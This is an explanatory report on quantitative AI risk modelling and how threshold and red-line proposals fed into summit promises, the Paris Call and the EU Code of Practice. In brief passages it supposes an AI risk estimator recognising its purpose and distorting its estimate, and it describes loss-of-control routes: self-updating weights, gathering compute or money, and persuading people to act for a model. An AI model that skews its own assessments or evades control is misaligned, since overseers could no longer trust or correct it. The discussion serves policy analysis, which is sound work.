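According to the risk models, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine cases, and most of all for fraudulent emails. An AI that could solve every task in both tests would raise the risk much further. In some cases AI raised the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more likely to work or more damaging. Neither beginners nor experts consistently gained more from AI.

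The expected loss fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but the research team also found that the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the original data. If most attacks cost $1 million and a few cost $100 million, leaving out the few makes the average much lower. The method therefore probably caused at least part of the fall.

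The models also assume that defenders don't improve in response, and that attackers can use everything an AI system is able to do, because people have so far found ways round most safeguards. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high. But the models leave out kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet, and the experts may not have allowed enough for rare disasters, which would make the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the results can help set priorities, such as which defences to strengthen first.

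*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, presents the approach as one that should also work for biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SaferAI began with cyberattacks because AI was already increasing the danger from them and because they are relatively easy to quantify. There is much less data on the other risks, so the nine cyberattack models are probably close to the best case for this approach.

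### CLTC's networks

In CLTC's January 2026 paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues began by criticizing most developers for setting yes-or-no limits that depend on words such as "significant" and "material", and many for comparing a new model with existing AI models rather than with a world without them. A few companies had used numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI proposed, in a test version of its framework, counting a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped that measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

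Each node in their Bayesian networks represents something uncertain, and new evidence about one node changes the estimates for all the nodes connected to it. In the invented chain, suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model helps with the technical problem. The probability of that step is 0.4 if the model helps and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.26 and the yearly risk is about 2.6%, which is below the tolerance of 3%.

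The developer then runs a test that 80% of helpful models and 20% of unhelpful ones would pass, and the model passes. Of every 100 such models, 30 would be helpful, and 24 of those would pass. The other 70 would be unhelpful, and 14 of those would pass. The chance that this model is helpful is now 24 out of 38, or 63%. This raises the average for the technical step to about 0.33 and the yearly risk to about 3.3%, which is above the tolerance. If the model had failed, the yearly risk would have been about 2.2%.

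A network can include defences in the same way, for example with a node for how many companies use good email filters. But it becomes hard to fill in as it grows. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, somebody may have to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it's hard to model attackers and defenders who respond to each other. The paper proposes the method but doesn't set a definite threshold.

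### Wide bands instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues worried more about dangers that nobody had thought to model. Their group, CARMA, chose to cover many dangers roughly instead of a few in detail. Assessors go through a list of a system's abilities, specialised knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it could plausibly get and everything else stayed the same.

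They look for harm from a model's competence as well as its incompetence. For example, a model could endanger a hospital by making mistakes in its work there or by skillfully helping somebody break into the hospital's computers. The worst cases may combine the two, such as a system that plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

For each danger, the assessors trace the path to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They estimate the probability of each step and combine these estimates. They then assign the result to one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands. The top likelihood band runs from one in ten to certainty, and the bottom one is below one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would look more reliable than it is.

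Bands are less misleading, but they can hide changes that matter. The hypothetical 2% risk and the doubled risk of 4% fall in the same band, so this method would not show the difference that led the developer to look for a safeguard. It is better suited to distinguishing a one-in-50 risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

The rules lean towards caution. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that still holds up after discussion. The summary for each group of features shows the worst case rather than an average. Assessors also write down their assumptions and evidence. For example, if a red team gets past a filter in 30% of its attempts, assessors may use that result for one step, but they have to explain how closely the test resembles a real attack.

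CARMA put this procedure into a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when the paper came out. Specialists in risk assessment commented on drafts and liked how the procedure breaks scenarios into parts. The paper reports no assessment of an actual AI model and no study of whether two teams would reach similar answers.

### What 22 experts could not settle

People from these projects met at a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues published an account of it in 2026. The account's 11 authors include people who built SaferAI's models, CLTC's network and CARMA's procedure, so it isn't an independent judgement of the three, but it discusses their weaknesses quite openly.

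The workshop paper compares SaferAI's approach with CLTC's. SaferAI starts from particular attacks and estimates the damage they cause, which helps show where a defence would do the most good. CLTC starts from a limit and models the conditions that determine whether AI has crossed it. The two approaches overlap, since SaferAI also writes its chains as Bayesian networks. The participants largely agreed that the field would need several models, because a model built to decide whether a risk is too high may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best.

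Some researchers have compared using several risk models to weather forecasting, which combines models built on different assumptions. If two risk models give different figures for the yearly damage but both rank the same safeguard first, a developer can still act on the ranking. This is reasonable only if the models' errors are independent. Models that draw on the same few experts and the same two tests could agree and all be wrong.

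Adding detail to a risk model may not help, because each new quantity could be related to all the others. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at one part of a cyberattack is probably good at others too. Modelling all the relations would require estimates that nobody has, and some participants doubted that the extra complexity was worth it.

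The hardest question was how to tell whether a risk model is right. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to help prevent. The participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. If experts estimate that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step, researchers can test that estimate with an uplift study. Modellers can also vary each assumption to see which ones affect the result most. This would show them where an error would be most serious, but not whether their assumptions are correct.

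The participants also disagreed about using AI to simulate the experts. The appeal is that human experts who understand both AI and a field such as biology are scarce and expensive. But an AI model would then be estimating the danger of AI models, and a more capable one might recognise the estimate's purpose and distort it.

Nobody has taken responsibility for keeping the risk models up to date. Some participants thought that developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should check them with their own information. An organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it. The participants wanted updates after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the people who do this work have enough money and staff to keep up.

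Participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent groups. They noted that governments have pressed that panel to be conservative, and AI developers would have similar reasons to want low estimates. They also suggested a neutral service like the one NASA runs for aviation, which collects reports of incidents that companies hesitate to share with a regulator. Some details of an attack model would also help attackers, so participants proposed publishing the general results and giving the rest only to trusted technical bodies.

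Companies may have to model risks before researchers agree on how to do it. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but according to the workshop paper, there is no agreement on what that is.

### Is an AI model enough like a reactor?

A reactor has a limited number of parts, and engineers know what each is supposed to do. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, says quantitative analysis depends on a complete set of known failure scenarios, or classes of scenarios. Nobody has such a set for a general-purpose AI model, which millions of people can use for things its developer never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

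They reply that assessors can search classes of danger systematically even if they can't list every case. That should find more than a company's usual short list does, but it can't show that the list is complete. The workshop participants accepted that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk. If the tolerance is 3% and one chain already comes to 4%, the developer knows that the risk is too high, provided the estimates are sound. But if all the modeled chains together come to 1%, the total could still exceed the tolerance, because the missing chains might add another 5%.

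The reactor study had a similar gap. It left out sabotage because its team had no good way to estimate how often people would try it. Most AI misuse models are about people who cause harm on purpose and who, unlike a faulty pump, change their plans when something blocks them. The comparison with nuclear power is therefore weakest for misuse, where AI researchers have done most of their modelling.

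AI risk analysts also lack accidents to learn from. The reactor engineers had no meltdowns to count either, but they had failure records for pumps, valves and power supplies, many of them from other industries. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a web page about CARMA's method, argues that unprecedented risks call for more use of analytical models, theory and expert testimony. That is a good reason to try, but expert testimony about a step doesn't show how often it fails. Experiments with novices could supply some of the missing data for today's models, but not for models that don't exist yet. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to find out how well they would have done without it.

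Estimates made without data may be too unreliable to guide policy, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events or by deducing it from a well-tested theory, but they argue that neither is possible for human extinction from AI. Forecasters must then rely on personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

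The objection was to estimates of extinction risk. It is weaker for common crimes, where some of the estimates can be checked against evidence within a year or two. Murray and colleagues also defend publishing uncertain numbers because they let experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one means 1% and the other 20%. This seems to be a good defence of using numbers in research.

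It is a weaker defence of using them to decide whether to release a model. In the invented chain, suppose that experts put the last step somewhere between 0.01 and 0.25 instead of at exactly 0.05. With the safeguard in place, the yearly risk would then be between 0.6% and 14%, instead of the 3% in the table. Even that range is narrow for a step that nobody has observed. A developer that published only the 3% figure would appear to have met its limit exactly.

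Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think the language of safety engineering can mislead. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is mainly about military uses of AI, they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones while keeping much of the vocabulary. People may then assume that an AI system meets the standards of a nuclear plant when it has met much weaker ones. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that technologists, who worry about losing an arms race, have taken over a decision about acceptable harm that belongs to the public.

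Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not prevent a company from choosing a risk tolerance of 10%, though readers who see the term "risk tolerance" in both fields might expect AI limits to be about as strict as nuclear ones. The British nuclear limit is a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, whereas SaferAI's example of a tolerance for AI was a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage. The harms are different, and SaferAI was only explaining its method.

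SaferAI agrees with these critics that a democratic process should set the limit. Numbers may also make a weak limit easier to notice, since anyone can compare 1% with one in 10,000, but not with a phrase like "meaningful uplift". But the critics' objection stands until developers publish the tolerance along with the estimate and somebody outside the company can reject it.

In their most general reply, Murray and colleagues say that engineers in nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods and learned from failures along the way. The history of the reactor study supports this. Its estimates were crude, as its reviewers said, but it was still useful because it directed attention to small leaks and human error. SaferAI's models might be useful in the same way.

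But the NRC had advantages that AI researchers lack. Reactors run for decades with much the same equipment, so each year of operation improved the estimates for the next. An AI developer may replace its model before anyone has finished assessing the old one. The NRC could also require operators to hand over information, and it had a permanent staff to study it. It took 20 years to go from the first study to a general policy of using PRA, and in that time it never let good early numbers justify removing a plant's other protections.

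## Did this research shape the promises made at the AI summits?

No international body has power over frontier AI comparable to the NRC's. Since 2023, governments have instead asked developers for promises at a series of summits. Some of these promises resemble proposals from GovAI, CLTC or SaferAI, but that is weak evidence that the proposals influenced them. Researchers and officials may both have borrowed from older industries, and researchers sometimes borrow from officials.

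Four kinds of evidence help to separate influence from coincidence. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Drafting: somebody from the research groups helped to write the promise.
2. Credit: the text, or the people who wrote it, name the research as a source.
3. Wording: the promise shares a phrase or a structure with earlier research.
4. Timing: the research came first.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the words are unusual. Nearly all the experts in GovAI's 2023 survey wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, so a government that later asked for the same thing could have got the idea from almost anyone. Timing is mainly useful for ruling influence out, because a paper published after companies signed a promise can't have caused it unless officials saw an early draft.

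### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, thought the summit helped set the tone of the global conversation, with strong American support. A few days before the summit, the government published a paper on emerging safety processes at frontier developers. The paper was a menu of nine kinds of practice, including red-teaming, protecting a model's weights from theft, and watching for misuse.

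The first item on the list was "responsible capability scaling". A developer would set risk thresholds in advance, specify extra safeguards for each, and prepare to pause if it reached a threshold without those safeguards in place.

The wording suggests that ARC Evals and Anthropic were the source. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had taken effect less than six weeks earlier, had nearly the same name and the same structure of triggers, safeguards and a pause. The government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, so officials could take ideas directly from the companies.

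The case for GovAI's influence is weaker. Several of the nine practices were also in its survey, which came out in May, but the survey recorded ideas that were already popular. The British paper used the term "risk thresholds" almost eight months before GovAI published its paper on them.

We can't tell from personal links between researchers and government who wrote a particular sentence of the promises. GovAI's Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, which the British government launched at Bletchley, and she could have brought ideas from research into government. Henry de Zoete was advising the prime minister at the time of the summit and joined the Oxford initiative only afterwards, so he could have brought ideas from government into research.

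### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced the most specific promises. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The commitments follow much of the risk-management cycle. A company has to assess a model's risks throughout the model's life, including before training. It has to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check how close its models are to them. It also has to explain how it will keep the risks within the thresholds and what it will do if it can't. In the extreme, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

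This addresses part of Campos's complaint of October 2023, because a company now has to decide in advance what it will not accept. But each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". It doesn't have to quantify the likelihood or severity of harm, so it can comply by using a capability threshold.

The signed text doesn't name individual drafters or credit any research group, so any evidence of influence has to come from its wording and timing. Its most distinctive word, "intolerable", could have come from GovAI but more likely came from British safety regulators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had published a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations in 1988, and the British government co-hosted the Seoul summit.

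A note to the commitments is closer to GovAI's work. It allows companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, or the setting in which people use it. GovAI's threshold paper discusses the first two at length, but it came out in June, a month after the companies signed.

The researchers were presumably already writing the paper in May, and they may have shown drafts to officials or advised them in person. An email, a dated draft or an official's acknowledgement would be evidence that they deserve credit for the promise or even drafted it. Without such evidence, the paper is less likely to have been a source of the promise, because it was published afterwards.

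There is better evidence that the Seoul summit influenced the researchers. CLTC took the word "intolerable" from the Seoul commitments and wrote its recommendations on intolerable risk to help companies and governments carry out those commitments.

On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU went further than the companies by agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as those from models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France. Shared thresholds could have addressed a weakness of the company promises, which make nobody responsible for the total risk from all developers.

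### San Francisco, November 2024

The companies now had to write frameworks, and few had done so before. On 21 and 22 November 2024, the British institute and GovAI held a conference in San Francisco where developers and researchers discussed how to write them. CLTC published its working paper on intolerable risk the same month.

As an organiser, GovAI could shape who attended and what they discussed, which is a more direct route to influence than publishing a paper. But the companies had made their promise six months earlier, so GovAI could affect only how they carried it out. CLTC's paper was well timed to help them do that, but the timing alone doesn't show that any developer used it.

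### Paris, February 2025

Some researchers hoped that the Paris summit would produce shared risk thresholds. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, said governments should learn from civil nuclear power and aviation. CFG's summary, *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, recommended that governments set interim risk thresholds, agree on common terms, and create national AI regulators to apply international safety standards.

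The French hosts had priorities other than risk. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city, and the discussion of a new international report on AI safety took place in a back room.

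The governments' final declaration contained no shared thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Experts interviewed in *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) called the summit a missed opportunity.

The proposals were discussed at a session on thresholds that the British institute and the OECD held around the summit. SaferAI took part, along with Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU's AI Office, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The organisers' account cites Koessler and colleagues for aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

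The account gives the figure under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier models are new, keep changing, and have left few records of past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to say in advance what could go wrong. Aviation also counts failures per flight hour, and AI has no equally natural unit, because an hour of running a model could cover one conversation or a million. The account does not raise this last difficulty.

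Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The American history partly supports both sides, because engineers estimated the risk of a meltdown early on but the NRC adopted numerical goals only about a decade later.

The participants also discussed how to turn a limit on risk into a limit on capability, the step GovAI's proposal depends on. Because nobody was sure how to model the risks, developers had set their thresholds in quite different ways. Most had focused on similar dangers (weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy), which some participants thought risked groupthink. They also warned against applying one standard to all three, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks from autonomous models are newer.

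The participants also acknowledged that any threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that expressing the threshold as a probability can hide that judgement.

GovAI's work therefore reached the people who discuss thresholds, through this session and the expert survey it ran with the OECD a few months earlier. But the session left open how to measure risk and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and it produced no promise from a government or a company.

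### The campaign for red lines

CeSIA and The Future Society tried to use public pressure to get a promise on red lines, which are things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it, whatever the benefits. Setting a red line doesn't require estimating probabilities, so campaigners can explain it to a president or a voter in one sentence.

CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, announced the campaign on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2025) lists CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as the text's developers. The campaigners released the text at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September and asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. According to Segerie, they also presented it at the Security Council.

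More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, and European lawmakers were among the supporters (Armangau, 2025, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*). The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists more than 300 prominent people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. More than 90 organisations have also joined.

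The text mentions dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but its examples of red lines are in a separate list of questions and answers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that "the central question is what are the lines!" Segerie replied that the examples were in the questions and answers, and conceded that some possible red lines are useless and that some might do harm. A speaker at the Security Council had suggested that AI should never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons, and Segerie disowned that red line.

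Habryka's objection is serious. GovAI's survey had already shown how easily experts agree with abstract statements, and 300 people who want red lines may want different ones. But the campaign was asking governments to negotiate, and a full list would have given each of them something to reject before the talks began. In the comments on the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one reader was disappointed that the text did not mention human extinction, while another thought extinction might be too vague for such a document.

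### Trying to write the lines

The Future Society asked 76 experts from 16 countries which lines to draw at the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. The experts came from governments, universities, civil society, national AI safety institutes and frontier developers, and spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their ideas into seven areas:

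- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The ideas had notable support in the discussion groups, but the experts did not reach full consensus on them.

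One proposed threshold would keep a model off the market if it could shift people's beliefs, or make them emotionally attached to it, enough to threaten the autonomy of a large share of its users. Researchers could test for this with an uplift study that also measures how persuasive the model is when it works alone. But somebody would still have to decide how much manipulation is "material", and the harm may vary from person to person and appear only years later.

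Several participants feared that regulators might never deal with such harms if companies could demand quantifiable evidence before anyone acted. CLTC's advice to err on the side of safety fits this view better than SaferAI's insistence on numerical probabilities.

To prevent loss of control, participants proposed banning systems that update their own weights while running, without human involvement. They also wanted to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial and cloud-computing services, so that a misbehaving model could not gather resources. Other participants saw problems with both ideas. Developers already use AI to improve AI, and because the change is gradual, any cutoff looks arbitrary. A capable model denied direct access to these resources might persuade a person to act on its behalf.

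A red line does not remove the measurement problem. A ban on one specific design, such as live updating of weights, may be fairly easy to check, but a ban on "superhuman persuasion" is a capability threshold in simpler language. It requires the same tests and the same argument about where to set the threshold.

The political obstacles were at least as large. Participants thought that a universal line on loss of control would need the United States and China to agree, and that governments would claim exemptions for national security. One of their more practical recommendations was that regulators measure whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. This would leave companies drawing some of the lines that campaigners had wanted governments to draw.

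### New Delhi, February 2026

CeSIA took the argument to the next summit, in New Delhi, where it helped run a workshop on unacceptable risks alongside the official programme. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended the summit. Its declaration had seven parts, which the hosts called chakras, and one covered safe and trustworthy AI. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (seven chakras and zero constraint for AI) counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary", more than any other word except "AI".

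CeSIA blamed this partly on the Trump administration, whose representative Michael Kratsios said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The heads of three leading developers had sounded more willing. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to coordinate on AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a minimum of shared standards, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a treaty that China would sign was possible. These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would accept, because a company risks little by making them while Washington is certain to refuse.

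CeSIA supports the idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The IAEA sets international safety standards for nuclear energy and sends missions to assess and inspect facilities. CeSIA thinks some of its methods would work for data centres, despite the obvious differences. Most of the doubts raised in Paris about the nuclear comparison concerned copying the industry's use of probabilities, but inspectors could check compliance with a red line without calculating any.

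The governments in New Delhi did not adopt any red lines, but the campaign had some success outside the summit. In the same month, 145 professors in Germany demanded binding safety rules and an international agreement with red lines. CeSIA described this as an echo of its own call. The wording and timing fit that description, although "red lines" is a common phrase in diplomacy.

### The Paris Call, November 2026

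Governments became more interested in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days later, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. China called for shared global governance there, and the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

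Macron then held a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The text remained open to others. A copy published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

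*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed the commitments in Seoul.

The signatories made three main promises. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accepted responsibility for safety according to their role, under the oversight of national authorities. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents, with confidential channels for whistleblowers.

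Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Rules about releasing a model would not cover dangers at those stages. The promise on outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now lets outsiders test very little could argue that it need not change.

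The Paris Call sets no shared risk limits. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but it doesn't repeat the companies' promises to set thresholds or to stop if they cannot stay within them. The 2026 text is therefore weaker on risk limits than the 2024 one. The shared thresholds that 27 countries and the EU wanted by February 2025 are still missing.

Some of its language resembles the research groups' advice. Developers are to work on a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, which is roughly the purpose of GovAI's three lines of defence. They should also have reporting lines that protect their researchers. But many codes of corporate governance contain similar advice, so the overlap is weak evidence that the research influenced the text.

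Henry Papadatos of SaferAI signed the declaration, as did LawZero (the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation) and two other groups. They approved of the text but may not have helped write it. The declaration credits earlier diplomatic meetings and statements, including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the appeal that the 20 or so leaders made in September. The declaration mentions neither the research on thresholds nor the campaign for red lines.

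Canada's copy of the declaration lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification". The addition would matter to CeSIA, which wants somebody to check compliance, but the declaration doesn't create a body to do that. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

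According to Stanciuc, CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement. It had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit, arguing that voluntary principles are easy to sidestep. The criticism of the Paris Call is well founded, since the text sets no deadlines or penalties and relies on national authorities to set and enforce the standards.

Macron argued for the declaration by saying that AI already poses real risks to collective security and that everyone involved has to act together. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that about 50 people joined the talks in Paris or online. Macron said they had backed three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The declaration's stated aim is to lay foundations.

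There is a reasonable argument for starting with comparable test results, which would make a shared limit easier to agree on and apply. But the companies had already agreed in Seoul to set their own thresholds without waiting for a common method, and the Paris signatories could at least have renewed that promise or set a date for shared limits.

SaferAI and CeSIA came out of the same French network and both want binding rules, but one signed and the other complained. Signing may get a group into the talks on the common framework, where the details of risk management will matter. If those talks produce nothing, the group's signature will have helped make a weak promise look respectable.

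## How did the ideas enter law and technical standards?

Several members of the research groups helped draft the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, which is the closest the groups have come to writing law. The European Commission can fine an AI developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas the Paris Call has no penalties. The groups had a much smaller visible role in California's frontier AI law. They also work on technical standards, but these take years to develop and do not yet cover frontier models properly.

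### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) points out that the Act does not specify which tests would provide meaningful evidence. The Code supplies much of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

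The European Commission's AI Office began the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. It set up four working groups and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on each one. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

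Three of the working groups dealt with safety, and each had someone from the research network among its three leaders. Marta Ziosi of the Oxford initiative was a vice-chair of the group on assessing risks. Nitarshan Rajkumar, now a visiting fellow at the initiative, was a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, under Yoshua Bengio. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on internal governance, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

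This is evidence of drafting, the strongest of the four grades used earlier for the summit promises. It shows that the network helped shape the Code, but it can't show who proposed a particular clause. The nine leaders revised one another's work in response to a great many comments, and most of them held no position in any of these groups.

### How the safety chapter works

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it follows roughly the same cycle as ISO 31000.

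A company begins by looking for risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then writes scenarios for the serious ones. It has to include four risks whatever it finds:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large or sophisticated cyberattacks
- people losing the ability to direct, correct or shut down a model
- manipulation that targets large populations or important decision-makers

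The Code's list of four risks is poor evidence of CLTC's influence. CLTC's eight categories of intolerable risk include similar ones, but the first draft of the Code already contained versions of all four in November 2024, and several developers had by then been testing for similar dangers for a year. The duty to look for risks beyond the list is a more distinctive link to the research, because Campos had complained in 2023 that company policies had no process for finding unknown dangers. Even so, the drafters could have found the same duty in a standard risk-management textbook.

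Next, the company has to model each risk, starting from its scenarios, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in numbers, on a grid of likelihood and severity, or in a single word such as "moderate". This requirement is much looser than SaferAI's proposal, which required a number for the probability. A company could satisfy the Code without producing anything like SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks.

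The rules for accepting a risk are the closest to the groups' proposals. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must base the tiers on the model's abilities and may add other measures, such as risk estimates. It must also describe the safeguards it expects to need at each tier and explain why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

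Suppose a company's second cyber tier starts at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 55%. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. If the company's engineers think better tools could add ten points to the score, the company should treat the model as if it had already reached the second tier. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place.

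The tiers have to be measurable, but a model's tier can depend heavily on how the company summarises its measurements. Emmerson and colleagues sorted 19 public tests into the Code's four categories and ran them on 18 models, varying the wording and setting of each question. When they counted each model's worst answer to a question instead of its average, the safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. A company that averages its results could therefore place the same model in a lower tier than a company that uses the worst answers.

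GovAI has the strongest claim to have influenced these rules. Its 2024 paper on thresholds came out five months before the first draft of the Code, and Anderljung, who co-wrote it, became a vice-chair. But Anthropic's safety levels had the same basic structure in 2023, and the Seoul commitments had already called for companies to set thresholds. The Oxford initiative's memo on risk tiers is less likely to have influenced the Code, despite the shared term, because it appeared in June 2025, three months after the third draft had used "systemic risk tiers". Ideas probably moved in both directions, since the same small network was involved in both documents.

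The Code lets each company choose its own risk tiers, which it must justify to the AI Office, rather than adopting the proposal that regulators decide how much risk is too much. The Office can object, but the Code gives it no common limit on deaths or probability to judge the tiers against. The company also makes the first proposal and has most of the information.

Finally, the company has to assign responsibility for risk at every level. The Code distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving the board independent assurance that the system works. The executive in charge of monitoring should not also run research or product development. This structure closely matches the three lines of defence that Schuett had recommended to AI companies in 2022, with the board above them. Anderljung's working group was responsible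 for this subject, and he and Schuett had written papers together at GovAI. But banks have used the same model for years, so another member of the group could have suggested it.

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk: early versions of the final four, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies should consider, which angered civil-society groups. In the final version, companies have to look for risks to fundamental rights, but they don't have to define tiers for discrimination unless they conclude that it is a systemic risk of their model. By contrast, CLTC had widened its recommendations to include discrimination during the same winter.

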